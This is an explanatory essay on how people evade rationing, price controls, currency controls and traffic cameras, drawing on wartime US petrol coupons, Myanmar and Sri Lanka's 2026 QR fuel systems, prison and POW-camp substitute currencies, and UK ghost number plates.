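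By July the gap between informal and official prices seems to have narrowed. *The Iran War and Rising Fuel and Fertilizer Prices* (Masias, Minten and colleagues, 2026) reports that fuel was selling for up to twice the official price, compared with more than three and a half times in DVB's March figures. The two reports may cover different places, but the official price had also risen. Petrol at the pump peaked in April at 88 per cent above its pre-war level and was still 57 per cent above it at the end of June. A higher official price makes evasion less profitable, but it also hurts the poorer buyers whom price controls are supposed to protect.

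If a government holds the price down without rationing, the goods go to whoever queues longest or knows the seller. Rockoff gives an example based on the American petrol shortage of 1979. A driver saves $2 by buying ten gallons at the controlled price of $1.00 a gallon instead of a market price of $1.20. If she waits half an hour and her time is worth $8 an hour, the wait costs her $4, which raises the effective price to $1.40 a gallon.

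Coupons partly address this. They guarantee everyone a minimum amount, so people have less reason to pay inflated prices, and producers need coupons to match their output, which makes goods harder to divert. But the coupons themselves become valuable. At Myanmar's March prices, a coupon for one litre of petrol would have been worth up to 7,200 kyat. Paper coupons are also easier to steal, hide and copy than petrol.

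### Petrol coupons in wartime America

The United States rationed petrol mainly to save rubber. Nine-tenths of its rubber had come from the Far East, and Japan had cut off that supply. People who drove less wore out fewer tyres. Rationing began in seventeen eastern states in May 1942 and went nationwide that December, under the Office of Price Administration (OPA). According to American Heritage's *Sorry No Gas*, every car owner received a basic ration, at first four gallons a week, and about half obtained more by convincing one of 5,600 local boards, staffed largely by volunteers, that they needed it.

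Drivers handed their coupons to the filling station, which passed them to its wholesaler, and the next delivery depended on how many gallons the coupons covered. Dealers who sold petrol without collecting coupons would therefore run short unless they could get coupons some other way. Criminals sold them coupons for 8 to 15 cents each. Dealers could then sell extra petrol to favoured customers above the controlled price and use the bought coupons to balance their records.

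Many of these coupons came from the local boards, where security was lax. One board had enough coupons in stock to last 137 years. In the first eighteen months, thieves carried out 650 robberies and took coupons for 300 million gallons, an average of about 460,000 gallons per robbery, or a year's basic ration for more than 2,000 drivers. Counterfeiters also switched from banknotes to coupons. In March 1944, police in Boston arrested members of a Detroit gang who had 26,000 forged coupons sewn into the linings of their overcoats.

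Some drivers got petrol without coupons and without a criminal supplier. The blog post *Gasoline Rationing and the Black Market During WWII* (Automobile and American Life, 2015) describes how a writer for *Collier's* magazine drove from the Mexican border to the Canadian one in 1943 by talking stations into serving him without coupons. Some refused, but many sold him petrol at the regular price. He found that truckers got extra coupons by claiming to have used petrol that was still in their tanks, and that the rules allowed retailers to build up a surplus. The price-gap explanation doesn't fit this trade very well, because much of the country had plenty of petrol and a dealer with a surplus could do a stranger a favour without losing anything.

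The OPA responded by making coupons traceable. Drivers had to write their licence number on each one, and from March 1944 the coupons for supplementary rations carried serial numbers. Maxwell and Balcom (1946), in *Gasoline Rationing in the United States, II*, also list "invalidation cycles" and mailing centres among the measures against the informal market. OPA centres checked returned coupons and traced bad ones to the dealers who had accepted them. The agency fined these dealers, closed the worst offenders or deducted petrol from their deliveries. The deduction was a well-chosen penalty because it left dealers with little gain from illegal sales and good reason to check coupons more closely. A dealer who had used forged coupons to cover 500 illegal gallons, for example, could lose 500 gallons from the next delivery.

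By the end of the war, more than 4,000 stations had lost their licences and 32,500 drivers had lost their coupons. *Sorry No Gas* dates the informal market's peak to about a year before the crackdown began to take effect in the winter of 1944–45. This would be one round of escalation between evaders and authorities, but nobody recorded detection rates, so it is unclear how much of the market's decline was due to better tracing.

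### How much petrol was diverted?

The estimates measure different things, and some are second-hand. The first two rows of the table give the quantities as percentages of the daily civilian allocation, which American Heritage reports as 50.4 million gallons.

| Estimate | Size | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Coupons stolen from ration boards in the first eighteen months | 300 million gallons, or about 1 per cent of the allocation | Leaves out forged coupons and thefts elsewhere |
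| Forged coupons discovered in late 1944 | 1.5 million gallons a week, or about 0.4 per cent | Leaves out forgeries that nobody discovered |
| The OPA's estimate of illegal sales | 5 per cent | The agency was judging its own programme |
| Maxwell and Balcom's estimate of illegal purchases | 8 per cent | Known here through a later essay |
| Sociologist Marshall Clinard's estimate of station operators who ever broke the rules | 20 to 50 per cent | Counts people, not gallons |

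The OPA figure and the 8 per cent both appear in Gronek's *Black Markets during World War II*, a student essay that cites the original publications. Clinard's range comes from American Heritage. It is compatible with the much lower percentages for petrol, because the total could be small if half of all operators cheated at some point but most did so rarely.

Another estimate is hard to believe. In the spring of 1944 *Newsweek* quoted Chester Bowles, the head of the OPA, as saying that illegal coupon transactions totalled a billion dollars a month. If 5 per cent of the petrol was illegal, that would be more than $13 per illegal gallon, at a time when dealers paid 8 to 15 cents for a coupon. Either the figure included much more than petrol coupons or it was far too high.

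Other goods are even harder to measure, because sellers can raise a price without changing the number on the label. *The U.S. Economy in WWII as a Model* (Rockoff, 2016) describes manufacturers who shrank candy bars, and others who dropped their cheap lines so that customers had to buy expensive ones. Economists have repeatedly tried to correct the wartime price indexes for such changes, and Rockoff takes the wide range of their results as a sign of the difficulty. Even at its peak, rationing applied only to goods that made up slightly more than 20 per cent of the consumer price index, according to *World War II* (1984), a chapter of Rockoff's *Drastic Measures*.

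Rationing still achieved most of what the government wanted. Civilian petrol consumption fell by 20 per cent in 1942 and by another 20 per cent in 1943. The average car covered 9,663 miles in 1941 and 6,366 in 1943. Even if the true rate of illegal sales was 8 per cent, those sales didn't come close to cancelling out the fall in consumption.

### Why Britain had less evasion

Britain had its own thieves and forgers, but the evidence suggests that people evaded controls less there than in the United States. Mills and Rockoff (1987), in *Compliance with Price Controls in the United States and the United Kingdom*, considered several explanations and concluded that the key was "the degree of regimentation". The British government controlled every stage of production, limited the range of products at each stage and spent relatively more on managing and enforcing the controls.

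If officials follow cloth from the mill to the shop, anyone who diverts a bale has to explain the gap at the next stage. A factory that may make only a few approved garments cannot quietly stop making the cheap ones. In the United States, the OPA had to deal with these evasions one at a time, and Rockoff points out on Econlib that detailed product standards tend to make the bureaucracy bigger and more intrusive. Britain had accepted much of that intrusion from the start.

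The statistical support is weaker than the argument. Mills and Rockoff estimated how prices moved with the money supply, income and interest rates between 1915 and 1960, then added the number of violation cases relative to national output. Prices were lower when there were more cases. But widespread evasion can also lead to more cases, so they used a method meant to separate cause from effect. Their price index may also have missed some illegal prices. They say that many questions remain and claim only that the results are consistent with their explanation. With only two countries to compare, it is also difficult to rule out other explanations, such as differences in how close the war felt or how much people trusted the government.

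Trust mattered in America. Bowles thought that 2 to 5 per cent of people were inherently dishonest, 20 per cent would obey any regulation without question, and the remaining 75 per cent wanted to be honest but didn't want to be suckers. These figures were one administrator's impressions, but the ban on pleasure driving supports them. In January 1943 the OPA forbade all such driving on the eastern seaboard, even for people who had saved coupons for it. Inspectors began questioning people on their way to concerts and weddings. Bowles called the ban a "fiasco" that everyone soon recognised as unenforceable. It probably saved very little petrol, and the government lifted it in September.

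### Myanmar in 2026

Myanmar's military government first restricted driving by number plate, a rule that was easy to check by eye. From 7 March, cars with even plates could drive only on even dates and cars with odd plates only on odd dates. The QR system started in major cities on 12 March. A driver showed a registration document, known locally as the wheel tax, and station staff used a ministry app to generate a code that blocked further purchases at any station for 24 hours. The daily petrol limit was two litres for motorcycles, four for three-wheelers and 12 for private cars. Within a week, DVB was reporting the informal price of up to 10,000 kyat.

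On 23 March the Ministry of Energy announced a stricter nationwide version. Customers could buy fuel only once or twice a week, depending on engine size, and the codes drew their data from barcodes on vehicle certificates, according to Bloomberg's *Myanmar to step up vehicle fuel rationing as shortages grow* (2026). Drivers on long trips could buy more along the way if they showed a receipt for their previous purchase.

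In April the national system was running at only about 30 per cent of the country's licensed stations (just over 880 of 2,943). Outside the big cities, Masias and colleagues found informal cash limits on purchases, such as 5,000 kyat per motorcycle. Farmers received one or two gallons for each acre they cultivated, and only with a recommendation letter from the local authorities. Local officials could sell these letters, though Masias and colleagues don't report that any did.

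By the summer, people were copying the registration papers of other people's vehicles and using them to buy fuel, which the QR system charged to the real owners' quotas. A station worker in Yangon told DVB's Burmese-language service, for a report of 31 July, that this was happening everywhere. Once the screen showed that a number had used up its limit, staff couldn't sell any more fuel for it, even to the real owner. An owner in Mandalay described queuing for a long time and then learning at the pump that someone had already bought fuel on his car's quota.

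The ministry responded by offering owners a replacement code. Once an owner has one, the vehicle can buy fuel only with that code, so the copied papers stop working. To get one, the owner must supply an original letter from the transport authority confirming that the registration is genuine, copies of the registration and identity card, and details of purchases made at other stations under the vehicle's number, including the time, date and station name. A victim may have no easy way to find out where a stranger bought petrol. The Mandalay owner complained that the ministry should have done this from the start, since owners had faced the problem since the fuel crisis began.

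On 9 September the government scrapped alternate-day driving but kept the QR codes. DVB's *Myanmar regime scraps 'even-odd' fuel rationing system* (2026) gives the public's difficulty in getting around as the official reason. Driving on the wrong day carried up to a month in prison and a fine of 20,000 kyat. The fine was less than the margin on three litres of petrol in March, so prison and the loss of the car were the greater threats. Yangon residents said that motorists routinely bribed traffic police to avoid both.

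According to the government, the driving restrictions cut average daily fuel use by about 29 per cent, from 3.54 million gallons to 2.5 million. The number-plate rule probably caused only part of that fall, because over the same months fuel prices rose steeply, QR quotas limited purchases and government employees worked from home on Wednesdays. The figures also don't measure how much of the remaining fuel reached the people entitled to it.

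The government's decision shifts some enforcement from traffic police to the stations. This removes one opportunity for bribery, but pump workers still face the same price gap.

### Sri Lanka in 2026

Sri Lanka already had a digital ration system from its 2022 fuel crisis, and brought it back on 15 March 2026. From 6 a.m. that day, stations were not allowed to sell fuel without a QR code. In its official notice, *Implementation of the National Fuel QR Code System* (2026), the Ministry of Energy blamed illegal stockpiling for much of the unusually high demand. The weekly limits were 5 litres for a motorcycle, 15 for a car and 200 for a lorry. The weekly limit for a car was only slightly more than a car in Myanmar could at first buy in a day.

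Drivers who had kept the same vehicle and phone number since 2022 could download their old code. Many others had trouble registering. Weerasinghe, in *QR Code persists amidst glitches and hitches*, reports that the website crashed, rejected details that people had copied exactly from their documents and did not recognise new identity numbers. Buyers of second-hand vehicles had particular trouble because the old registration was often tied to the previous owner's phone. By 18 March, the state-run Ceylon Petroleum Corporation had corrected errors in the codes of nearly 600,000 people, according to News 1st's *CPC says QR Code Issues Fixed For 600,000 Fuel Users* (2026).

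The authorities added an override for people who were still locked out. Anyone who entered a vehicle's number and chassis number could cancel the existing registration and attach the vehicle to a new phone. This helped people who had just bought a car, but it also let anyone who knew both numbers for someone else's vehicle register it as their own. The authorities warned that misusing the override was a punishable offence. A day after the update, people were creating codes for vehicles that weren't theirs, and the Ministry of Digital Economy complained to the Criminal Investigation Department.

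News 1st's *Crackdown on Fraudulent Fuel QR Codes as 600,000 Generated in a Day* (2026) reports that people generated about 600,000 new codes in a single day. These are separate from the roughly 600,000 faulty codes that the corporation corrected. An unknown share of the new codes was fraudulent. Many must have been legitimate, because by 22 March the scheme had nearly 2 million new users among its 5,995,365 registrations, according to Daily FT's *Govt. probes phone numbers over fuel QR code abuse* (2026). Police were then investigating 153 phone numbers. That doesn't show that fraud was rare, since one phone may have obtained several codes and police can investigate only the cases that somebody notices.

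Other drivers falsely claimed they had no code. When officials checked with the police, they found that many of these drivers had already registered. From 18 March, inspectors could look drivers up on the spot.

Weerasinghe found that many stations were selling fuel without scanning customers' codes, in return for small bribes or as a favour to people they knew. A retired doctor filled two vehicles late at night at a relative's station. A teacher whose code hadn't worked for days went to a station that wasn't checking, because she needed petrol to get to work and collect her children. The missing scan looks the same whether the buyer is using a connection to avoid the ration, like the doctor, or trying to get around a technical fault, like the teacher.

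### Rationing that outlasts the shortage

President Anura Kumara Dissanayake told Sri Lankans in March that the controls were temporary and that the government would relax them quickly if fuel arrived on schedule. In April the chairman of the petroleum corporation said the QR system would continue indefinitely because the corporation wanted to move towards digital payments, adjust quantities for different types of vehicle and consider fuel subsidies for some groups (Bandara, 2026, *Sri Lanka to retain QR fuel system indefinitely amid global oil uncertainty*).

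Digital payments and subsidies don't depend on a shortage, although the crisis was still going on in April, so the chairman was not yet defending rationing without one. The United States ended petrol rationing immediately after Japan surrendered in August 1945, and by the end of that year only sugar was still rationed, as the Office of Price Administration (1946) reported to Congress. Paper rationing was expensive to maintain because it needed thousands of local boards and fresh coupons, and it also relied on the public's patience. A register of nearly six million people costs much less to maintain once it exists, and ministries can find new uses for it.

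There is a reasonable case for keeping the register. Sri Lanka could restart rationing quickly in 2026 because it still had the records from 2022, although many were out of date. A government could keep the register but record purchases only during emergencies. Sri Lanka instead plans a permanent system, which would give the state a continuing record of who buys fuel and where.

### What the codes stop, and what they don't

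QR codes are good at stopping one vehicle from buying twice under the same identity. With a shared database, a purchase at one station uses up the quota at every other connected station within moments. Wartime drivers, by contrast, could use a friend's spare coupons, and most attendants didn't mind. The Yangon station worker's account shows that the digital system does block repeat purchases, though in the cases he described it blocked the wrong person.

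Some of the fraud has therefore moved from forging coupons to using other people's identities, which changes who bears the loss. A counterfeit American coupon took petrol from the general supply, and no particular driver lost a ration. In Myanmar, each copied registration uses up the quota of one identifiable owner, who is then refused at the pump because of somebody else's purchase. This false positive gives the owner a strong reason to complain, so the authorities hear about the fraud sooner than they would about a well-made forgery.

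Sellers are harder to control with a QR code because they do the scanning themselves. Under the American system, a dealer's next delivery depended on the coupons the dealer returned, so illegal sales left a shortage of coupons that somebody had to make up. Authorities using a QR system could look for a similar gap by comparing each station's deliveries with its recorded sales. Weerasinghe asked the Ceylon Petroleum Corporation how it monitored stocks to prevent corruption by station owners, and received no reply. If nobody makes that comparison, a station can sell some of its fuel without scanning, and those sales will be missing from the database.

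A scan also can't show what happens to fuel after a driver has paid for it. Someone who needs less than the quota can buy all of it and sell the rest. One option is to make this legal. Rockoff discusses a "white market" in which people could openly sell ration tickets they don't need. Sellers would gain some income and buyers would get more fuel, but the total supply wouldn't increase. As far as Rockoff knows, nobody tried this in the Second World War, perhaps because it would have undermined the idea that everyone was making the same sacrifice. A phone app could easily handle such transfers, and they would take some business from the informal market, but poorer drivers might sell fuel they needed.

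The codes also exclude people who need fuel but lack the right papers. A car dealer in Yangon told DVB that unlicensed vehicles, including cars waiting to be sold, couldn't get fuel because their owners lacked the documents to register. In Sri Lanka the same thing happened to people with a new identity number or a recently bought car. Others had the right papers, but their quota was too small. One delivery operator in Yangon said he had to rely on informal fuel because he drove only within the city and couldn't use the allowance for highway trips. Such drivers add to the demand that keeps the informal price high. Unlike more frequent checks at the pump, faster registration and a larger ration for people who drive for a living would reduce that demand.

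## How do substitute currencies arise when money is scarce or controlled?

The informal fuel traders in Myanmar still took kyat, but sometimes people can't use official money for a trade, either because they have none or because an authority can see and block the payment. They may then adopt a substitute currency, a good or token that people come to accept as payment even though no authority has made it money.

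### Cigarettes in a prisoner-of-war camp

The best-known example comes from prisoner-of-war camps in the Second World War. Radford (1945), in *The Economic Organisation of a P.O.W. Camp*, described the trade he took part in as a prisoner in Italy and Germany. His camps usually held between 1,200 and 2,500 officers. They lived mainly on Red Cross parcels of tinned milk, jam, beef and chocolate, along with German rations, and received 25 or 50 cigarettes a week. The camp canteen sold so little for German marks that prisoners used them only to settle gambling debts.

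Prisoners all received about the same goods but had different tastes, so they had plenty to trade. A non-smoker would swap his cigarettes for a friend's chocolate. At first few people knew what things cost in other huts. According to one story, a padre set out with a tin of cheese and five cigarettes and came back with a whole food parcel and still had the cheese and cigarettes. Within about a month prisoners were quoting every price in cigarettes, and even non-smokers accepted them because they could spend them later. Notice boards then made prices more equal across the camp. The permanent camps in Germany also had a non-profit shop that sold prisoners' surplus goods only for cigarettes, and a shirt cost about 80.

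The weakness of this currency was that people smoked it, so cigarettes became scarce when deliveries stopped. Prices in cigarettes then fell, and people went back to barter. When several hundred thousand cigarettes arrived within a fortnight, prices soared. In August 1944 the supplies of food parcels and cigarettes both halved. Prices might have stayed level, but smokers gave up food more readily than tobacco, so food became slightly cheaper. Even a rumour could change prices. One morning in March 1945, within ten minutes of a rumour that parcels were coming, Radford sold a treacle ration for four cigarettes, after failing to get three. By ten o'clock the rumour had died out and nobody would pay even two cigarettes for treacle.

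The quality of the money also declined. An ounce of pipe tobacco counted as 25 cigarettes but made 30 hand-rolled ones, so a prisoner who rolled an ounce gained five cigarettes. Prisoners also took machine-made cigarettes apart and re-rolled them, until intact ones had almost vanished from trade and sellers had to inspect every cigarette. This is Gresham's law, by which bad money drives out good when both are accepted at the same value.

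Around the time of the Normandy landings in June 1944, the camp introduced paper money, partly to protect its new restaurant from these swings. The shop bought food with notes called Bully Marks, after tinned bully beef, and kept enough food to back every note. A Bully Mark was worth one cigarette while the restaurant was busy. After the August cuts, people no longer wanted to exchange scarce food for notes that bought snacks and tea. The Bully Mark fell to four-fifths of a cigarette and then further, and eventually only the restaurant accepted it, though holders received full value in coffee or prunes.

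The camp authorities also tried to fix prices. They published a recommended scale and crossed out any notice whose price differed from it by more than 5 per cent. This worked until the August cuts, when market prices fell and the scale came down too slowly. Trade moved off the notice boards to an informal market, which sold at a discount because the official price was too high, whereas fuel rationing creates an informal market because the official price is too low. Opinion turned against the scale and the authorities gave up. A ban on trading Red Cross toiletries, which went only to prisoners in real need, held because nearly everyone agreed with it.

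Berg (2013), in *Was "Cigarette-Money" in World War II POW Camps a Case of Commodity...*, disputes the usual reading of this story as the birth of money from a commodity. One difficulty with that reading is that the prisoners had used money all their lives. Radford insisted that the market grew out of need rather than conscious imitation, but the prisoners already thought in prices and needed only something to quote them in. The camp is better evidence of which goods people choose as money than of how money was first invented.

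### Why one good wins

In *On the Origins of Money* (1892), the Austrian economist Carl Menger argued that some goods become money because they are easier to resell than others. Someone who buys corn and has to resell it at once loses a few pence, but they would lose far more on an astronomical instrument or a Sanskrit manuscript. People with a hard-to-sell good therefore benefit from swapping it for one that sells easily, even one they have no use for, because they can then get what they want more quickly. At first only a few people notice this. Once they start accepting the easily sold good, it has more buyers, which gives everyone else a better reason to accept it. A good can become money this way without anyone planning it or passing a law.

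Goods sell easily if many people want them and they are easy to divide, carry and keep. Cigarettes did well on all of these in the camps, whereas a tin of diced carrots was worth practically nothing. Menger also counted legal and social limits on trading a good among the things that affect how easily it sells. A ban therefore makes a good less suitable as money. A price control can do the same to official money if sellers won't sell at the legal price, but people still want to trade in both cases.

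### When to accept something you don't want

*On Money as a Medium of Exchange* (Kiyotaki and Wright, 1989) models the problem as a game with three types of people and three goods. Each person wants one good and makes another, and no two types each want what the other makes. People meet at random in pairs and swap only if both agree. They can store one item at a time, at a cost each round that is lowest for good 1 and highest for good 3. The table shows the version used in *Learning to Speculate* (Duffy, 2000).

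| Type | Wants | Makes | Accepts without wanting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3, if it doesn't cost too much more to store |
| 2 | Good 2 | Good 3 | Good 1 |
| 3 | Good 3 | Good 1 | Nothing |

Type 2 people have an easy decision. Good 1 costs them less to store than their own product, and type 1 people want it. Type 1 people have a harder one, since good 3 costs more to store than the good 2 they already hold. A type 1 person holding good 3 can get good 1 from a type 3 person. With good 2, the same person has to find a type 2 person who happens to be holding good 1. Let *a* be the share of type 3 people who hold good 1 and *b* the share of type 2 people who do. Let *u* be the value of consuming the good one wants, *β* the weight that people give to the next round compared with this one, and *c*₂ and *c*₃ the storage costs. Accepting good 3 pays when

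*c*₃ − *c*₂ < *βu*(*a* − *b*)/3.

The 3 is there because only a third of meetings are with any one type.

In the experiments that Duffy describes, consumption was worth 100 points, *β* was 0.9, and storing good 2 cost 4 points a round, against 9 for good 3. If every type 1 person accepts good 3, all type 3 people and about 59 per cent of type 2 people end up holding good 1. A type 1 person with good 3 then has a 33 per cent chance of getting good 1 in the next round, compared with just under 20 per cent for one with good 2. The better chance is worth about 12.4 points, and storing good 3 costs only 5 points more. Type 1 people should therefore accept good 3, even though it is the most expensive good to store and they never consume it, and goods 1 and 3 then both work as money.

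If good 3 cost over 15 points more to store than good 2, type 1 people would refuse it and only good 1 would be money. Between 12.4 and 15 points, accepting good 3 benefits a type 1 person only if the others of that type refuse it, so no rule of always accepting or always refusing it can suit them all. Kehoe and Kiyotaki (1991), in *More on Money as a Medium of Exchange*, proved that the game still has a stable outcome if people can accept a good only some of the time.

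A token that nobody can consume can also become money. Guerrieri's lecture notes, *Money Search*, show that if the token costs nothing to store, people will accept it as long as they expect others to. In another equilibrium of the same model, people expect others to refuse the token, so it never circulates. An authority may therefore be able to suppress a token without seizing every one, if it can convince traders that nobody else will accept it.

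### Laboratory tests

Real people are more cautious than the model predicts. Ochs and Duffy (1999), in *Emergence of Money as a Medium of Exchange*, found that participants strongly preferred goods with low storage costs, even when accepting a costlier one would have earned them more. In five sessions with 108 people and the payoffs above, type 1 players offered good 2 for good 3 in 23 per cent of cases in the first half and 37 per cent in the second, whereas the model predicts 100 per cent. Type 2 players made their easy trade about 95 per cent of the time. Ochs and Duffy concluded that past payoffs mainly guided players' choices.

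Duffy then tried to make the benefit of good 3 easier to learn. With more type 3 players to meet, type 1 players made the offer 46 per cent of the time in the first half and 64 per cent in the second. When computers played the other two types exactly as the theory prescribes, and the participants knew this, they made the offer about 70 per cent of the time throughout. The comparison is rough because there were only two sessions of each kind. Participants also had only about 100 rounds per session to learn, while the prisoners had years.

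In an experiment in *The Coordination Value of Monetary Exchange* (Camera and Casari, 2014), participants could help an anonymous stranger at a cost to themselves. Without tokens, they did not develop a habit of helping one another in turn. When the experimenters introduced worthless tokens, participants began to give help in exchange for them and cooperated more.

*Money, inflation tax, and trading behavior* (Babutsidze, Bonetto and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 270 students in Osaka played the three-goods game in groups of 18. In some games, a computer confiscated each token with a probability of 8 per cent per round, and a player who lost a token had to pay 30 points to make a new good. The confiscation was meant to imitate inflation, but it also resembles police seizing a currency. With six tokens in the group, type 3 players offered their own good for a token 73 per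 cent of the time without confiscation and 54 per cent with it. With ten tokens, the figure fell from 83 to 50 per cent.

The students kept trading despite the confiscations, which hardly changed their consumption in the games with six tokens and lowered it by about 12 per cent in the games with ten. Real police don't choose people at random, and they can impose harsher punishments than taking the money, so enforcement outside the laboratory could easily have a larger effect.

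### Occupied Germany

When Germany surrendered in 1945, there were far more Reichsmarks than goods to buy, and the occupying powers kept the old price controls and rationing. People could buy their official rations with marks, but farmers and shopkeepers had little reason to sell anything else for marks at the legal price. On the informal market, people often paid in American cigarettes. The war had spread smoking, and cigarettes were scarce nearly everywhere, so even a non-smoker could count on trading them for something else.

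Sellers had avoided the mark because price controls kept them from getting a realistic price in it, as Menger's argument predicts. In June 1948 the authorities in the western zones replaced the Reichsmark with a much smaller quantity of Deutsche Marks and lifted many price controls. Goods quickly reappeared in the shops, and cigarettes soon stopped serving as money. Because the two reforms happened at the same time, it is hard to say how much each contributed.

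### Fish, stamps and noodles

American federal prisoners may not hold cash. Their wages and any money from relatives go into accounts they can use at the prison shop. For a long time they paid each other in cigarettes. Marginal Revolution's *The Economic Organization of a Prison* (2008) quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that mackerel replaced cigarettes in much of the federal system from about 2004, when the prisons banned smoking.

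The *Journal*'s account doesn't quite fit the dates in The Marshall Project's *The Case for Smoking in Prison* (2015). According to that article, federal prison shops stopped selling tobacco in 2006, and a formal ban on smoking and possession, with an exception for religious use, came only in January 2015. The *Journal* relied on former inmates and prison consultants, who may have been describing prisons that acted early. The ban probably helped mackerel replace cigarettes, but the timing alone can't prove it.

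Bans don't necessarily end the trade in tobacco. Lankenau (2001), in *Smoke 'em If You Got 'em*, compared bans with milder restrictions in 16 jails and prisons and found that bans tended to turn cigarettes from an everyday currency into expensive contraband. People still wanted to buy them, but a cigarette that costs several dollars is too valuable for small payments, such as paying someone to wash a shirt.

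Prisoners also used postage stamps. A 2006 opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin describes how a counsellor at the federal prison in Oxford, Wisconsin, searched an inmate on 16 March 2005 and found 57 stamps worth about $21, some of them wrapped in a packet of 20. In his report, the counsellor called such packets a common form of prison currency and charged the inmate with unauthorised possession and with lying about how many stamps he had. Stamps are difficult to ban because prisoners need them for letters.

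The sociologist Michael Gibson-Light attributes the spread of instant noodles as a prison currency to cuts that left prisoners with smaller and worse meals. *Noodles Supplant Cigarettes as Prison Currency of Choice* (Everett-Haynes, 2016) reports that he interviewed nearly 60 inmates and staff at a state prison between May 2015 and May 2016. Prisoners were using noodles to gamble and to pay for clothes, laundry and bunk cleaning. Gibson-Light does not think a tobacco ban caused this, because other research found the same trend in prisons that still allowed tobacco. Noodles were also replacing stamps and envelopes, which a smoking ban wouldn't explain. He observed only one prison himself, but his account shows that a substitute currency can change because people's needs change, without any new enforcement.

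### Dollar tokens under currency controls

Many governments restrict how much foreign currency people can buy, and banks enforce the limits by refusing payments. Some people get around these controls with stablecoins, which are crypto tokens that an issuer promises to redeem for a fixed amount of ordinary money, usually one dollar. Stablecoins are easy to divide and store, and many people want dollars when their own currency is losing value.

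In February 2021 Nigeria's central bank ordered banks to close the accounts of customers who traded in crypto. Much of the trade moved to direct deals between individuals, which banks found harder to recognise. The central bank relaxed the ban in December 2023. The analytics company Chainalysis estimated that Nigerians received about $59 billion in crypto in the year to June 2024, which suggests that the ban had not ended the trade. The figure is a poor measure of how many people used stablecoins as everyday money, because it includes crypto other than stablecoins and a good deal of speculation.

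Authorities can still act against people who use stablecoins. Most transfers appear on a public ledger, and Tether, the largest issuer, can freeze tokens and has done so at the request of police. Holders therefore risk confiscation, as the students in Osaka did. If holders react much as those students did, more freezing would make people less willing to accept the tokens, but many still would.

### Would a digital state currency end substitute money?

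A state could go further by abolishing cash and making everyone use a digital currency it issues. It could then see every official payment and refuse any it disliked. Some people expect informal trade would die out for lack of money.

Federal prisons already come close to a system of state-controlled money on a small scale. Prisoners have no lawful cash, and the authorities run both the accounts and the shop. Prisoners responded by using fish and stamps as money. *Endogenous Currency Formation in An Online Environment* uses the records of a trading message board to show how players of Diablo II, an online game where every item exists only as data, also moved from barter to a currency. It finds that the difficulty of arranging exchanges mattered more than traders' lack of information. A state currency that blocks certain payments would bring that difficulty back for the trades it blocks.

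People may also decline to use a new state currency while they have an alternative. Nigeria launched a digital version of its currency, the eNaira, in October 2021. Jookyung Ree of the International Monetary Fund found in 2023 that about 98.5 per cent of eNaira wallets were inactive in any given week. Because Nigeria had kept its cash, this shows only that people didn't want the eNaira, and we can't infer what they would do without cash.

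The prison comparison also has limits, because prisoners live side by side and mostly make purchases small enough to pay for with a few packets of noodles. Noodles would be impractical for buying a car or paying a supplier abroad. Abolishing cash would therefore make large and long-distance informal deals more expensive, and some people would give them up. Others would use foreign banknotes or stablecoins, and almost any durable good would work for small deals between neighbours. Germans stopped using cigarettes as money once official money could buy what they wanted, so a digital currency designed to block payments would give people more reason to look for a substitute.

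## How do people respond to cameras, plate readers and predictive policing?

Speed cameras prevent crashes, but mostly within a few hundred metres of the camera. In *Do Speed Cameras Save Lives?* (2017), the economist Cheng Keat Tang compared accident records near British cameras from before and after installation. Within 500 metres, accidents fell by 17 to 39 per cent and deaths by 58 to 68 per cent. The benefit faded with distance, and Tang found some signs of extra accidents further along the road, perhaps because drivers were making up lost time. He still estimated that another 1,000 cameras would save about 190 lives a year.

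Studies of whether cameras reduce crashes have to allow for the fact that authorities often install a camera after a year with unusually many crashes. If a junction averages four crashes a year but has eight one year, it will probably have about four the next year even without a camera. A simple before-and-after comparison would wrongly attribute that drop to the camera.

De Pauw, Daniels and colleagues (2014) measured speeds on Flemish motorways and found that drivers slowed by about 6 km/h at the camera but hardly at all before and after it. This is displacement over a very short distance. It is easy for drivers because they know where the camera is, just as drivers in Rajasthan soon knew where the fixed checkpoints were.

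Average-speed cameras time each car between two points. At a limit of 100 km/h, a five-kilometre stretch should take at least three minutes, so a driver who speeds on one part has to drive below the limit on another to avoid a fine. A 2016 study for the RAC Foundation, a British motoring charity, estimated that these cameras cut fatal and serious collisions by about 36 per cent. The cameras work only if both can read the car's number plate.

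Red-light cameras have a worse record. Houston voters ended the city's programme in a 2010 referendum, and Gallagher and Fisher studied the effects of the removal in *Criminal Deterrence When There Are Offsetting Risks* (2020). After the cameras were removed, collisions between cars crossing at an angle rose by 26 per cent, but other collisions fell by 18 per cent. While the cameras were in place, more drivers had braked hard at the lights, and the car behind sometimes hit them. Although drivers had obeyed the cameras, Gallagher and Fisher found no evidence that the programme had reduced accidents or injuries overall.

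Some newer cameras detect whether a car has stopped. Since July 2026, a Virginia law has let local governments use AI cameras at stop signs and pedestrian crossings. *Virginia's New AI Traffic Cameras Are Already Frustrating Local Residents* (Hawkins, 2026) describes a driver who received several tickets and got three withdrawn by writing to the company. The manufacturer says police must approve every ticket, but approved tickets can evidently still be withdrawn.

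### Number plates that cameras can't read

British police and councils use more than 18,000 automatic number plate recognition (ANPR) cameras to enforce speed limits, road tolls, parking rules and charges on polluting cars. Some drivers evade them with "ghost plates", which show the car's real number in a form the cameras can't read. Others use cloned plates, which show another car's number, so that car's owner receives the fines. Owners in Myanmar similarly lost their fuel quotas to people with copies of their registration papers.

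Illegal plates are easy to buy. Anyone can register as a number plate supplier for £40, and more than 34,000 people and firms have done so. The Vehicle Identification Group's *Ghost Plates Panel Event* (2025), a letter from academics and former surveillance camera commissioners to the Labour MP Sarah Coombes, says that nobody vets or monitors suppliers. The group found over 135 registered suppliers willing to make cloned plates.

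Newspapers and politicians often say that one in 15 British cars may have a plate that cameras can't read. The best-known source for this figure is *Ghosts on the Road*, a December 2025 report by a parliamentary group on transport safety. The group attributed the figure only to "recent reports", according to *UK's flawed number plates system "a threat to national security"*, an account of the report by the plate dealer Regtransfers. The figure had already appeared in Highways News' *West Midlands Police trial AI camera in ghost plate crackdown*, which credits the *Daily Telegraph*. None of these accounts mentions a survey that could have produced it.

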